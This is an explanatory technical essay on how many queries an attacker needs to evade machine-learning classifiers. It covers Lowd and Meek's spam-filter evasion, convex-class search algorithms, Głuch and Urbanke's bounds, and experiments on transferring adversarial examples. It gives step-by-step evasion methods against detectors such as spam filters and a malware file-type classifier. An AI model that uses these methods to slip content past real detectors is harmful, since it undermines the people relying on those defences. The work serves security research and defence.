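But the bound depends on the attacker not knowing that the boundary is flat. An attacker who knows the classifier is linear can use Lowd and Meek's method to find the weights, then calculate the nearest undetected point under Euclidean distance too. The number of queries is polynomial because the family of linear classifiers is much smaller than the family of all classifiers with a convex detected class.

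### Other ways of measuring distance

To compute the ℓp distance, the attacker raises the absolute change in each coordinate to the power p, adds the results and takes the pth root. The ℓ1 distance is therefore the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change in any coordinate.

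If the detected class is convex, the required number of queries is exponential in d for every p > 1, provided that the tolerance is small enough. Nelson and colleagues prove this for a < 2^((p−1)/p) − 1, or a < 1 for ℓ∞. As p approaches 1, the range of tolerances shrinks to nothing, which is consistent with ℓ1 being easy. For ℓ∞ the bound is

2^(d · (1 − H(a/(1+a)))),

where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). In 3,072 dimensions this gives about 10^518 queries for a = 0.1 and 10^75 for a = 0.5.

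The proof replaces directions on a sphere with the 2^d sign patterns, which record whether a query raises or lowers each coordinate. The oracle again detects everything within distance R, and the prover looks for a pattern that differs from every queried pattern in at least K coordinates. Each detected query agrees with this pattern in at most d − K coordinates, so the average progress per coordinate in the pattern's direction is at most R(d − K)/d. A flat boundary at that depth is consistent with all the answers and puts an undetected input at distance R(d − K)/d.

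To rule out such cuts for a = 0.1, the attacker needs enough queries that every possible pattern differs from some query's pattern in at most 279 coordinates. Only a tiny share of all patterns is that close to any given one, so the attacker needs exponentially many queries. The argument fails at a = 1, where the patterns may differ in up to half the coordinates. Two opposite patterns are then enough, because any pattern agrees with one of them in at least half its coordinates.

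For Euclidean distance, the argument with caps is much stronger than the sign-pattern argument, which covers only tolerances up to 0.41 and gives a lower bound of 10^309 queries for a = 0.1. For ℓ∞, the axis search achieves any factor greater than d, where d is 3,072 for the small image. Nelson and colleagues left open whether an efficient method exists for factors between 2 and d.

### When the undetected class is convex

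The geometry is better for the attacker when the undetected class is convex, as when an anomaly detector accepts inputs inside a sphere and flags everything outside it. Suppose the attacker wants the undetected input closest to their original input. A straight line to it from any other undetected input stays inside the undetected class, and every point along the line is closer to the original than the starting point was, so the attacker can't get stuck at a local minimum. If the detected class is convex instead, it may be a ball with several slices missing. The middle of each cut is then closer to the original than any undetected input nearby, and finding a shallow cut doesn't reveal where a deeper one is.

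When the undetected class is convex, Nelson and colleagues use a randomized algorithm by Bertsimas and Vempala that works for every ℓp distance with p ≥ 1, including Euclidean distance and ℓ∞. To decide whether an evasion of cost C exists, the attacker takes a random walk through the undetected class, starting from the undetected input they already have. At each step, they choose a random line through the current point, use labels to find where the class ends along it, and jump to a random undetected point on the line. After roughly d³ steps, the attacker's position is nearly uniformly distributed over the class.

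The attacker collects about d such points and averages them to estimate the centre of the class. If the centre costs more than C, they draw a hyperplane through it with all inputs of cost C or less on one side, and discard the other side. With high probability, this removes at least a third of the remaining volume. After about d rounds, either the attacker has found an undetected input of cost C or less, or so little volume remains that one is very unlikely to exist. With d rounds, d points per round and d³ steps per point, this takes about d⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The attacker then uses binary search to find the lowest cost that works.

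This is polynomial, but for the small colour image d⁵ is about 3 × 10^17, which would take nearly 9,000 years at a million queries per second. With 20 features, d⁵ is 3.2 million. A polynomial upper bound on queries therefore doesn't show that an attack on images is practical, just as an exponential lower bound doesn't rule out attacks with a generous tolerance.

An attacker who doesn't know which class is convex can run both searches. For ℓ1 cost, the total number of queries is still polynomial, whichever class is convex. But these guarantees require one class to be convex, and in a deep network generally neither is. Lower bounds extend more easily to larger families of classifiers, because adding classifiers to a family can't reduce the number of queries needed in the worst case.

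### Evading a boundary without reconstructing it

Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reconstructing the boundary of a general convex class can take exponentially many queries. Their ℓ1 attack needs only tens of thousands in the example. It can use far fewer queries because the attacker only has to find one point that is good enough for every classifier consistent with the answers so far, and those classifiers may disagree about almost everything else.

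Every query in the axis search changes a single coordinate of x. When the search ends, the attacker knows roughly where the boundary crosses some of the axes, but many differently shaped convex classes are still possible. All of them contain the corners that the classifier detected, so none of them allows the attacker to evade detection with a much smaller change to x than the one already found.

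With Euclidean distance, a classifier consistent with the attacker's queries may have a slice missing from its convex class in any direction the attacker hasn't covered, and the closest adversarial example depends on where that slice is. Evasion then takes exponentially many queries too. A proof that copying a classifier takes many queries therefore doesn't prove that evading it does. The defender also needs to show that what the attacker still doesn't know about the classifier affects which adversarial examples are acceptable.

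Lowd and Meek found a similar gap for linear classifiers whose features are all yes-or-no, such as whether an email contains a given word. Deciding whether a particular feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so learning which features matter is probably infeasible in the worst case. Yet with a polynomial number of queries, an attacker can always find a way to evade the classifier that changes at most twice as many features as necessary.

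The attacker starts with a legitimate email and counts how many words differ from the spam they want to send. They undo any difference that isn't needed to get past the filter. They also try to replace two differences with a single new one. If another email could get past the filter with fewer than half as many differences, at least one of its differences would lower the spam score more than some two of the current ones combined. The attacker could then still make a replacement. When no more replacements are possible, the email has at most twice the minimum number of differences.

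Lowd and Meek tested an optimized version on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against a naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against a maximum entropy filter. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. In more than half the successful runs, the disguise's cost was within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the label. Trained filters were therefore easier to evade than the theorem guarantees, although a quarter of a million test emails would be hard to send unnoticed.

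### Combining linear rules

Stevens and Lowd (2013) show in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* that, with yes-or-no features, two linear classifiers combined in a filter are enough to make evasion exponentially hard. Their argument builds on an example that Lowd and Meek give for general logical rules.

Suppose inputs have 100 features and a filter flags every input except two. The attacker knows one of these exceptions, which differs from x in all 100 features. The other differs from x in only 10 features, and the attacker doesn't know which 10. This filter can be built from two linear rules, one for each exception, and it flags an input when both rules fire. Each rule fires unless the input matches its exception in every feature, which is a linear test because it only counts mismatches.

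To improve on the known exception, the attacker must find the other exception. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose 10 features out of 100, and each query rules out only one of them. This is the same search as in the testing game, and the attacker must do it even if they would accept nine times the smallest cost.

The detected class is the intersection of two half-spaces, so it is convex, and the cost function is an ℓ1 distance. The axis search would therefore be efficient if the features were continuous, but it fails here because they take only yes-or-no values. Convexity determines the labels only of points that lie between other points, and no combination of yes-or-no values lies between other combinations, so the attacker cannot use convexity to infer labels without querying.

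Evasion can be just as hard when the filter instead flags an input if any rule fires. To leave the same two exceptions, one rule can fire unless the 10 features they share all have their changed values. Another 90 rules can compare the remaining features in a ring, each with the next, so that at least one rule fires unless those features are all changed or all unchanged. The undetected class is then the intersection of 91 half-spaces, and the attacker still has to guess the 10 features.

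The rules in both examples share features. Suppose instead that each rule uses its own features, the filter flags an input when any rule fires, and the attacker knows which features belong to which rule. No rule fires on the undetected email they start with, so if they change only the words that one rule uses, the filter's label shows whether that rule fires. The attacker can therefore use Lowd and Meek's method to evade the rules one at a time. The total number of word changes is the sum of the changes needed for each rule, so if the number for each rule is within a factor of two of its minimum, the total is too.

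## How does not knowing the training run limit an attacker?

The lower bounds so far apply to the hardest classifier in a family, which training may never produce. Someone attacking a real service may know what the network does, what kind of data it learned from and how it was trained, but usually doesn't know the exact training data or the random numbers used in training. Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries the attacker needs to make up for the missing information.

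### One rule for all inputs

The definition assumes two classes. A learning algorithm receives a random sample of labelled inputs and produces a classifier. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, the distribution that the sample comes from and the true label of every input, and has unlimited computing time. The attacker doesn't know the sample or any random choices the algorithm makes, such as a neural network's initial weights.

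After q label queries, the attacker commits to a perturbation rule p, which moves each input x to a point p(x) at most r away. The rule's error rate is the share of inputs x for which the classifier gets p(x) wrong. The attacker succeeds if this rate is at least half the adversarial risk. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker succeed in at least 99% of training runs, so the failure probability κ is 0.01.

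Głuch and Urbanke modelled this on an attack by Papernot and colleagues. In that attack, the attacker queries the target to label a set of inputs, trains a substitute network on them and uses the substitute to build adversarial examples. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker no longer needs access to the target.

Randomizing doesn't help the attacker here either, because their success rate is an average over training runs. A query complexity of zero can also be good for the defender. If training always produces a classifier with no adversarial examples within r, the adversarial risk is zero. Half of that risk is also zero, so every rule counts as a success even with no queries.

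### What a fixed rule can achieve

An attacker who makes no queries has to use the same rule against every training run. Let P be the highest probability with which any single rule succeeds. Theorem 1 of Głuch and Urbanke gives a lower bound for attackers who do make queries:

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

As in the guessing games, the proof counts the leaves of the attacker's decision tree. Each leaf has a rule for perturbing inputs. A training run fixes the classifier and therefore all its answers, so each run leads to exactly one leaf. The rule at any one leaf works in at most a fraction P of training runs, and q queries give at most 2^q leaves, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most 2^q · P. This must be at least 1 − κ, which gives the bound.

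If the best fixed rule works in 1% of training runs, the attacker needs at least 7 queries, because log₂(0.99/0.01) ≈ 6.6. If it works in half of them, the lower bound is only one query. If it works in 99%, the attacker needs none.

Głuch and Urbanke use entropy instead of counting leaves to finish the proof, which gives a slightly stronger result. An attacker who sometimes stops early must still make at least log₂((1 − κ)/P) queries on average over the runs in which they succeed.

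### From accuracy to a number of queries

P is hard to calculate, because it is a maximum over every possible perturbation rule. Theorem 4 replaces it with quantities that are easier to interpret. It assumes that at least 99% of training runs produce a classifier with risk at most δ, and that at least 99% produce one with adversarial risk at least η. It also assumes that no input within distance r of the data fools more than a share Cδ of training runs, for some constant C. This last assumption limits how widely adversarial examples transfer between networks, so we can call it the transfer condition. The theorem then gives

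q ≥ log₂(η/(3Cδ)).

The proof starts with any fixed rule p. For every input x, the point p(x) lies within r of the data, so at most a share Cδ of training runs misclassify it. Averaged over inputs and training runs, the rule's error rate is therefore at most Cδ. But to succeed against a classifier with adversarial risk η, the rule needs an error rate of at least η/2. By Markov's inequality, this happens in at most a share 2Cδ/η of runs. For instance, if the average error rate is 1%, the rate can reach 50% in at most 2% of runs. P is therefore at most about 2Cδ/η, and Theorem 1 gives the result. The formula has a 3 instead of a 2 to allow for the few runs in which the risk or the adversarial risk falls outside its limit.

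Głuch and Urbanke cite an experiment in which a network learned to tell two concentric spheres apart in 500 dimensions. Its estimated risk was 10^−20, and its adversarial risk was about 1/2. With C = 1, the formula gives 63.9, so an attacker would need at least 64 queries. C may be much larger than 1 here, because the attacker can move inputs into the gap between the spheres, where a classifier is more likely to be wrong than on the spheres. But even C = 10^10 would give a bound of 31 queries.

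For a classifier with more ordinary accuracy, the bound is tiny. If the risk is 1% and the adversarial risk is 100%, the formula with C = 1 gives 5.06, so an attacker needs at least 6 queries. Halving the risk adds one query to the bound.

| Cδ | Bound for η = 1 | Bound for η = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−20 | 64.9 | 63.9 |
| 10^−6 | 18.3 | 17.3 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
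| 0.5 | none | none |

The proof of Głuch and Urbanke's theorem uses δ only through the product Cδ, although they present the theorem as a security guarantee that grows with accuracy. If some inputs near the data fool a large share of training runs, C is huge, and even a very accurate classifier gets no protection.

A network's accuracy limits how strong the guarantee can be. The transfer condition covers the unperturbed inputs too, so Cδ can't be smaller than the average risk. For a network that is right 95% of the time, Cδ is at least 0.05, so the theorem can't guarantee more than three queries, even if the network's adversarial examples never transfer.

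The stated condition is also stricter than necessary, because a single ambiguous photograph that most networks get wrong would violate it. For each input x, we can instead take the largest share of training runs that any one point within r of x fools, and then average this share over all inputs. The proof gives the same bound with this average in place of Cδ, so the bound depends on whether typical inputs have adversarial examples that transfer between training runs.

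### Do adversarial examples survive retraining?

Głuch and Urbanke note that neural networks often combine high accuracy with high adversarial risk, and their formula gives its largest values in this case. But the transfer condition also requires adversarial examples to be in different places for different training runs. If typical inputs have an adversarial example that fools half of the retrained networks, the formula gives the logarithm of a number below 1, which is negative, so the lower bound is trivial.

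*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) comes close to testing how much not knowing the training run limits an attacker. The researchers trained a perturbation rule against one ResNet-18, a common type of image network, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. They then showed the perturbed images, unchanged, to four other ResNet-18s. The first network got 2,336 of 9,085 perturbed images wrong, and each of the other four got between 82% and 91% of those 2,336 wrong. Across all 9,085 images, the perturbation lowered the four networks' accuracy by 39 to 56 percentage points.

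This is also a direct test of Theorem 1, because the attacker used one rule for all inputs and made no queries to the four targets. By Głuch and Urbanke's definition, an attack succeeds if its error rate is at least half the target's adversarial risk. Adversarial risk can't exceed 100%, so the rule succeeded on the two targets where its error rate was 58% and 54%. It also succeeded on the other two, where its error rate was 49% and 48%, unless their adversarial risks are above 98% and 95% respectively. If a rule succeeds in half of all training runs, the bound in Theorem 1 falls to a single query.

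The experiment doesn't match the definition exactly. The five networks have different training hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), whereas Głuch and Urbanke keep the learning algorithm fixed and vary the sample. The source was also trained against the perturbation rule, which probably explains why it resisted the rule better than the targets did. And the method penalizes large perturbations instead of enforcing a limit, so r has to be the largest change that the rule makes to any image, and that change might be visible. Still, the perturbations transferred even to four vision transformers, which process images quite differently from a ResNet. They also misclassified 73% to 81% of the images that the source got wrong.

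A company might defend a network by retraining it and keeping the new weights secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests this defence on Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify file types so that it could send each attachment to the right malware scanner. An attacker with the weights could make Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the files.

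The researchers then considered an attacker much like Głuch and Urbanke's, who knows the architecture and training code and can collect similar data, but doesn't have the company's exact training set or weights. This attacker trains a substitute with a different random seed and builds adversarial examples on it. These examples fooled the target less often than examples built with the target's own weights, but the attack remained effective without any queries. The researchers concluded that retraining and other standard forms of randomization didn't reduce the attack's success rate by much, and developed a different defence.

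In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds, each about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. For a set of 20 images, they looked for one pattern of changes that would give every image the same wrong label. These patterns worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that the attacker hadn't used to find them. However, the limits on the change to any pixel value ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, and changes that large would be easy to see if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

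A low transfer rate in an experiment doesn't show that the condition holds, because the condition covers every point near the data, not just those a particular attack finds. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many attacks with the same source network (a ResNet-50) and perturbation limit. A basic iterative gradient attack fooled the source on 99.6% of images but transferred to VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5% and to a vision transformer on 7.5%. GRA, an attack designed for transfer, raised the transfer rates to 84.6% and 46.3%. The attacker that Głuch and Urbanke describe would have an easier task, because they know the target's architecture.

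The condition is most plausible when the allowed perturbation is very small. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared a ResNet-50 with four copies trained from other seeds. At the smallest perturbation sizes, many adversarial examples for the original network had little effect on the copies. At larger sizes, most exploited patterns in the data that all the networks had learned. The researchers also built adversarial examples that wouldn't transfer. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label for 86% of these, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. This suggests that examples specific to one training run often occupy small, irregular regions, similar to the hidden regions behind the exponential bounds. But the attack used to compare the networks wasn't designed to find examples that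 transfer, and one that was might have found shared examples even at small sizes.

Some learning tasks may have adversarial examples that transfer to every network. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove that every learning task has at least one of three things: a watermark (hidden behaviour that lets an owner recognize their model), a defence against adversarial examples, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack is an efficient method of producing inputs that look like ordinary data and fool every efficient defender. They use cryptography to construct a task that has such an attack, and for a task like this, keeping the training run secret gives no protection.

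### An upper limit on entropy bounds

Theorem 1 can also greatly understate the number of queries needed when adversarial examples don't transfer. Suppose training can produce N different classifiers. The most likely one has a probability of at least 1/N, and a rule designed for it works at least that often. P is therefore at least 1/N, so the bound is at most log₂ N. If the attacker knows everything about the training run except a 32-bit random seed, the bound is at most 32 queries, however large the network is.

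The network with an adversarial example at one of 2^d corners shows how much this can matter. Suppose the data consist of a single input x, and training picks the corner at random. Any fixed rule moves x to one point, which is adversarial with probability at most 2^−d, so Theorem 1 gives a bound of about d, or 3,072 queries for the small colour image. An attacker actually needs about 2^d queries, or 10^925.

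The proof loses so much because it allows for a tree in which every answer divides the remaining possibilities evenly. A tighter bound would require some information about the queries. Suppose we add d inputs far from x, and the label of each reveals whether the hidden corner raises or lowers a different coordinate. An attacker can now find the corner with exactly d queries. The best fixed rule works no more often than before, so Theorem 1 gives the same bound for the original and modified networks, and that bound is exact for the modified one.

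The same gap occurs in exact learning, where a learner uses label queries to identify an unknown function from a known list of N functions. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) proves that this takes at least log₂ N queries, or log₂ N − 1 if the learner randomizes and is right at least three quarters of the time. But *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) gives an example where no finite number of queries is enough. Each function in the list equals 1 at one whole number and 0 everywhere else, so an adversary can answer 0 to every query.

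*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) adds a lower bound that measures this difficulty, the extended teaching dimension. For any fixed table of answers, even one that matches no function in the list, there is a smallest number of queries that leaves at most one function agreeing with the table. The extended teaching dimension is the largest such number over all tables. For a prize in one of 1,024 boxes, the worst table answers "no" everywhere, and the dimension is 1,023, while log₂ N is 10. The paper also gives an upper bound that combines the two quantities. In this example it is about 2,046 queries, twice the 1,023 needed. An attacker doesn't always have to identify the classifier, though, so these results don't carry over directly to evasion.

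Theorem 4's transfer condition does support a much larger bound if the attacker can only query inputs within r of the data, perhaps because the service rejects anything unusual. (This is a short extension of the argument, not a theorem from the paper.) The attacker knows the true labels, so they can predict the answer to each query, and each prediction is wrong in at most a share Cδ of training runs. As long as the predictions are right, the attacker follows a fixed list of queries and ends with a fixed rule. The probability that any of the q answers is a surprise is at most q · Cδ, and the fixed rule works with probability at most 2Cδ/η when the adversarial risk is at least η. To succeed in 99% of training runs, the attacker therefore needs

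q ≥ 0.98/(Cδ) − 2/η.

For the hidden corner, where Cδ is 2^−d, this bound gives about 2^d queries, which is the right order of magnitude. With C = 1, a risk of 1% and an adversarial risk of 100%, it gives 96 queries, compared with 6 from Theorem 4. For a network with 95% accuracy, the bound guarantees at most 18 queries, and if half of the retrained networks share an adversarial example, it guarantees none.

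## Which learning methods are proved costly to attack?

Theorem 1 gives a large bound only if every fixed perturbation rule fails against nearly all training runs. Głuch and Urbanke prove that this condition holds for nearest-neighbour classification and for a simplified model of a small neural network, both on artificial data.

### Nearest neighbours on two lines

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) stores its training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. Głuch and Urbanke analyse a task in which the inputs lie on two parallel line segments of length m, a distance z apart, and each segment is one class. The training set contains about m random points from each segment, so neighbouring examples are 1 apart on average. The attacker may move an input by up to z/10.

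The classifier is vulnerable in long gaps between examples. If the attacker pushes a point on the upper segment straight down by z/10, the point ends up 0.9z above the lower segment, which usually has an example almost directly below. The classifier gets the point wrong if every upper example is more than about 0.9z away, which requires a gap of at least 1.79z. For z = 3, about 1 gap in 200 is that long.

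The answer to a query depends only on the training examples near the queried point, so the attacker learns nothing from it about gaps farther along and has to search the segments one stretch at a time. The number of stretches is proportional to m.

Theorem 2 of Głuch and Urbanke shows that, if z is large enough, an attacker who must cause nearly as many errors as a white-box attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to m. A white-box attacker knows where the gaps are and can also move points sideways into them, while a fixed rule moves points without that knowledge. The rule may happen to work well in one stretch, but the chance that it beats the average by a fixed percentage over m nearly independent stretches is exponentially small in m. Similarly, the chance of calling at least 60% of fair coin tosses correctly is about 10^−10 for 1,000 tosses and 10^−89 for 10,000. Theorem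 1 takes the logarithm of such probabilities, which here would give 33 and 296 queries.

The words "nearly as many" matter because the main definition of query complexity requires only half of the white-box error rate. For z = 3, a rule that pushes every point straight towards the other segment achieves about 80% of that rate without any queries, assuming examples densely cover the other segment. The rule's share falls below half only around z = 15, where about one gap in 450 billion is long enough to exploit. For realistic training sets, the theorem is therefore about how many queries are needed to find the last part of the errors.

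A learner could instead fit a straight line between the two segments. Głuch and Urbanke expect, but don't prove, that two binary searches are then enough for an attack. Ten queries at each end of the segments locate the line to within about z/1,000, however large m is. A support vector machine, which places the line as far as possible from both classes, would put it about halfway between them if m is large. No adversarial examples then exist within z/10, so the query complexity is zero, and on this task the support vector machine is more robust than the method that takes many queries to attack.

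### An ellipsoid between two spheres

The neural-network result uses a task that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier must tell which sphere an input is on. Checking whether the input's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 solves the task perfectly.

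The researchers trained a quadratic network, which has one hidden layer of units that square their inputs. In suitably rotated coordinates z₁, …, z_d, its boundary is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² = 1.

This is an ellipsoid that extends 1/√αᵢ from the centre along axis i. The network is perfect if the ellipsoid fits between the spheres, so each of these lengths must be between 1 and 1.3, and every αᵢ must be between 0.59 and 1.

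With d = 500 and a million training samples, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range. Yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10^−20. A typical point has a small coordinate along every axis, so the sum averages over all the αᵢ, and values that are too high cancel values that are too low. An adversarial perturbation instead moves the point towards the axes where the network is wrong.

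Głuch and Urbanke give this network an adversarial risk of 1/2 at a radius of about 0.18, but in the original paper 0.18 is the average distance to the nearest error for a different network, with two hidden layers of ReLU units. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on about 50 million fresh samples, every αᵢ was in the right range and no adversarial examples remained. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another learning method produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The vulnerability therefore comes from the learning method and the amount of data, not from the task.

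The data look the same from every direction, so any reasonable training algorithm is equally likely to produce an ellipsoid in any orientation. This makes the attack difficult, because even an attacker who knows the algorithm and all the αᵢ doesn't know which way the axes point.

### What symmetry proves

Głuch and Urbanke prove a bound of order d only after replacing the ellipsoid's errors with a single cap that covers 1% of one sphere and is centred in a random direction. On the inner sphere, the cap's edge is about 2.3/√d from the equatorial plane, or 0.10 when d = 500. The attacker may move inputs by that distance, so a white-box attacker can push half of the sphere's points into the cap.

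The proof compares two caps in nearly perpendicular directions. An attacker can move some points into either cap but not into their overlap, so a fixed rule must choose one cap for each of these points. A rule that is almost perfect against one cap therefore can't be almost perfect against the other. In high dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so each rule is almost perfect against only an exponentially small share of possible caps. Taking the logarithm gives a lower bound of order d on the number of queries.

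The constants in the proof are small. The proof uses only directions within 1.8° of perpendicular and covers only attackers who must achieve about 99.96% of the white-box error rate. For an attacker who succeeds a third of the time, it gives no bound for d = 500, 3 queries for d = 3,072 and about 110 for d = 150,528. Allowing any angle between 45° and 135° instead gives about 1,500 queries for d = 3,072 and covers attackers who must achieve 99% of the white-box rate.

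Głuch and Urbanke also prove that an attacker who needs only half of that rate can succeed with on the order of d queries. The attacker queries random points on both spheres and averages the misclassified ones. Each misclassified point leans only slightly towards the centre of the cap, but averaging cancels out the differences between them. The attacker then moves every input in the direction of the average.

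An ellipsoid with many wrong axes has many separate regions of errors, so Głuch and Urbanke also consider k smaller caps. Their bounds for this case depend on an unproved cap conjecture, which states that attacking a single cap covering 0.01/k of a sphere takes order d queries, even if the attacker only needs to reach 1/(2k) of the white-box error rate with probability 1/(3k). They call their lemma equivalent to the k = 1 case of the conjecture, but it is weaker, because that case covers an attacker who needs only half of the white-box rate.

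The proof extends the bound from one cap to many by turning an attack on k caps into an attack on one. If the caps are independent, the attacker can invent the other k − 1 and work out their answers without queries. If the caps have a fixed arrangement that is rotated as a whole, the attacker has to simulate all of them with rotated copies of the real one. Each simulated query then takes k real queries, so the bound falls to order d/k.

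| Errors | Number of queries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One random cap | At least order d for nearly the white-box error rate | Proved |
| One random cap | Order d is enough for half the white-box rate | Proved |
| k independent caps | At least order d | Follows from the cap conjecture |
| k caps in a fixed arrangement | At least order d/k | Follows from the cap conjecture |
| The trained quadratic network | At least order d | Needs a further conjecture |
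| The trained quadratic network | Order d² is enough | Expected |

The further conjecture is that attacking the trained network takes at least as many queries as attacking the caps, because the network's errors are more random. The axes of an ellipsoid are perpendicular, so a fixed arrangement is the closer model. But with 325 wrong axes in 500 dimensions, d/k is less than 2, so the bound of order d/k is trivial. No proof or refutation of either conjecture seems to have appeared since 2021.

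The caps also assume an error rate of 1%, far above the trained network's 10^−20. For very low error rates, Głuch and Urbanke instead use their accuracy theorem, which requires the transfer condition. Symmetry supports part of this condition, because it makes all points on the same sphere equally likely to be misclassified. The condition is an assumption for points near the spheres but not on them.

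They expect order d² queries to be enough because an ellipsoid centred at the origin has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, or 125,250 for d = 500. A simple attack supports this. It uses binary search along a line through the centre to find where the label changes, and the distance from the centre to that point gives one linear equation in the parameters. At 20 queries per line, the attacker would need about 2.5 million queries to cover 125,250 lines.

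Głuch and Urbanke also claim that limiting queries increases the radius a classifier can withstand by a factor of order √d, but this claim relies on an incorrect limit. They compare their radius, which is of order 1/√d, with a limit of order 1/d for any classifier with a 1% error rate facing a white-box attacker. The single cap exceeds that limit. For d = 3,072, a perturbation of 4/d raises its share of misclassified points only from 1% to about 1.2%. Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit of order 1/√d, the same order as Głuch and Urbanke's radius, so the claimed advantage disappears.

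### Adding randomness on purpose

A defender can also create uncertainty deliberately. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) divides the input space into random cells no wider than the distance between the two classes. Every input in a cell gets the label that the original classifier gives to most of the data there. A cell can't contain data from both classes, so its label is wrong only if the original classifier was wrong on at least half of the data in it. The new classifier therefore makes at most twice as many errors on unperturbed inputs as the original.

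An input is vulnerable only if a small perturbation can move it into another cell. To protect an input from a white-box attacker, the whole ball of allowed perturbations has to fit inside its cell, which limits the protected radius to order 1/d of the class separation. An attacker who doesn't know the random cells has to choose one perturbation blindly, which increases the protected radius to order 1/√d of the separation.

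The method uses cells because randomized smoothing, which averages over random noise, can fail badly. Smoothing gives an input the label that the classifier most often returns for noisy copies of it. Głuch and Urbanke construct a task in which smoothing raises the error rate from at most e^(−0.01d) to at least 25%. For d = 3,072, the error rate before smoothing is below 5 × 10^−14.

Their 2021 paper turns the defence into a query bound:

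q ≥ order of (class separation)/(√d × radius).

For a classifier to withstand 100 queries in 3,072 dimensions, the protected radius can be at most about 1/5,500 of the class separation, up to constants. If colour values range from 0 to 1 and the closest images from different classes are 10 apart, the protected radius is at most about 0.002, which is less than the 0.004 needed to change one colour value by a single brightness level.

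Głuch and Urbanke present this bound as a rephrasing of their earlier theorem and give no separate proof. It doesn't follow from Theorem 1 alone, which would give roughly the logarithm of the bound, or 7 queries instead of 100. As stated, the bound also fails if the defended classifier has no adversarial examples, because the query complexity is then zero. The defence is also slow, because labelling the cells requires data from nearly all those that matter, and their number can grow exponentially with the dimension.

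### Degrees of freedom

Głuch and Urbanke suggest that the number of queries an attack takes is closely connected to the number of degrees of freedom. A fitted line in the plane has two free parameters, an ellipsoid has about d²/2, and a 1-NN boundary can depend on all 2m training examples. The number of degrees of freedom can differ from the number of weights. With 1,000 hidden units and d = 500, the quadratic network has 500,002 parameters, but its boundary depends on only 125,250 numbers.

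The usual measure of a classifier family's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. Głuch and Urbanke note that an attack can need far more queries than the VC dimension. One example is the family of networks with an adversarial example hidden at one of 2^d corners. No network in this family misclassifies points near two different corners, so the family can't label two points in every possible way. Its VC dimension is therefore 1, but an attack takes about 2^d queries.

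But this example is also a problem for counting degrees of freedom, because choosing the corner takes only d yes-or-no decisions. The number of degrees of freedom can predict how many queries an attacker needs only if most answers reveal something new about the boundary, as they do for the line and the ellipsoid.

Learning methods are also hard to compare because they need different amounts of data. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the bound for 1-NN extends to higher dimensions, where nearest-neighbour methods can need on the order of 2^(d log d) examples in dimension d. If so, an attacker would need an enormous number of queries, but the defender would have to store just as many examples.

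Głuch and Urbanke give no comparable bound for trained deep ReLU networks. Gilmer and colleagues trained such networks on the spheres, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and the average distance to the nearest error was always close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. This pattern didn't hold for images of handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3, but they constructed a set containing 1% of the digits that was 6.59 away on average. The geometry that places errors so close to typical points on the spheres therefore doesn't explain why the digit network's errors are so close.

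## How much does each answer give away?

The bounds for nearest neighbours and random caps assume that each answer is one of two labels, which gives the attacker at most one bit. Many services return more, such as a probability for every class. By Fano's inequality, an attacker who must identify one of K equally likely possibilities, as in the guessing games, still needs at least ((1 − κ) log₂ K − 1)/b queries if each answer carries at most b bits.

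A label from a list of m classes carries at most log₂ m bits. A probability rounded to four decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most 13.3 bits. The table applies these limits to an attacker who must find the one corner out of 2^3,072 where a network has an adversarial example, and who may fail with probability 0.1.

| Answer | Maximum bits per answer | Minimum number of queries |
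|---|---|---|
| One of 2 labels | 1 | 2,764 |
| One of 10 labels | 3.3 | 832 |
| One probability, four decimal places | 13.3 | 208 |
| One probability, 32-bit number | 32 | 87 |
| Ten probabilities, 32-bit numbers | 320 | 9 |

These minimums apply even when the answers reveal as much as each format permits. The corner network described earlier takes about 10^925 queries with any of these formats, because nearly all its answers are the same. The table is more useful for a provider who doesn't know how much the network's answers reveal. That provider can guarantee at least 832 queries by returning only one of ten labels, but just 9 by returning ten full-precision probabilities.

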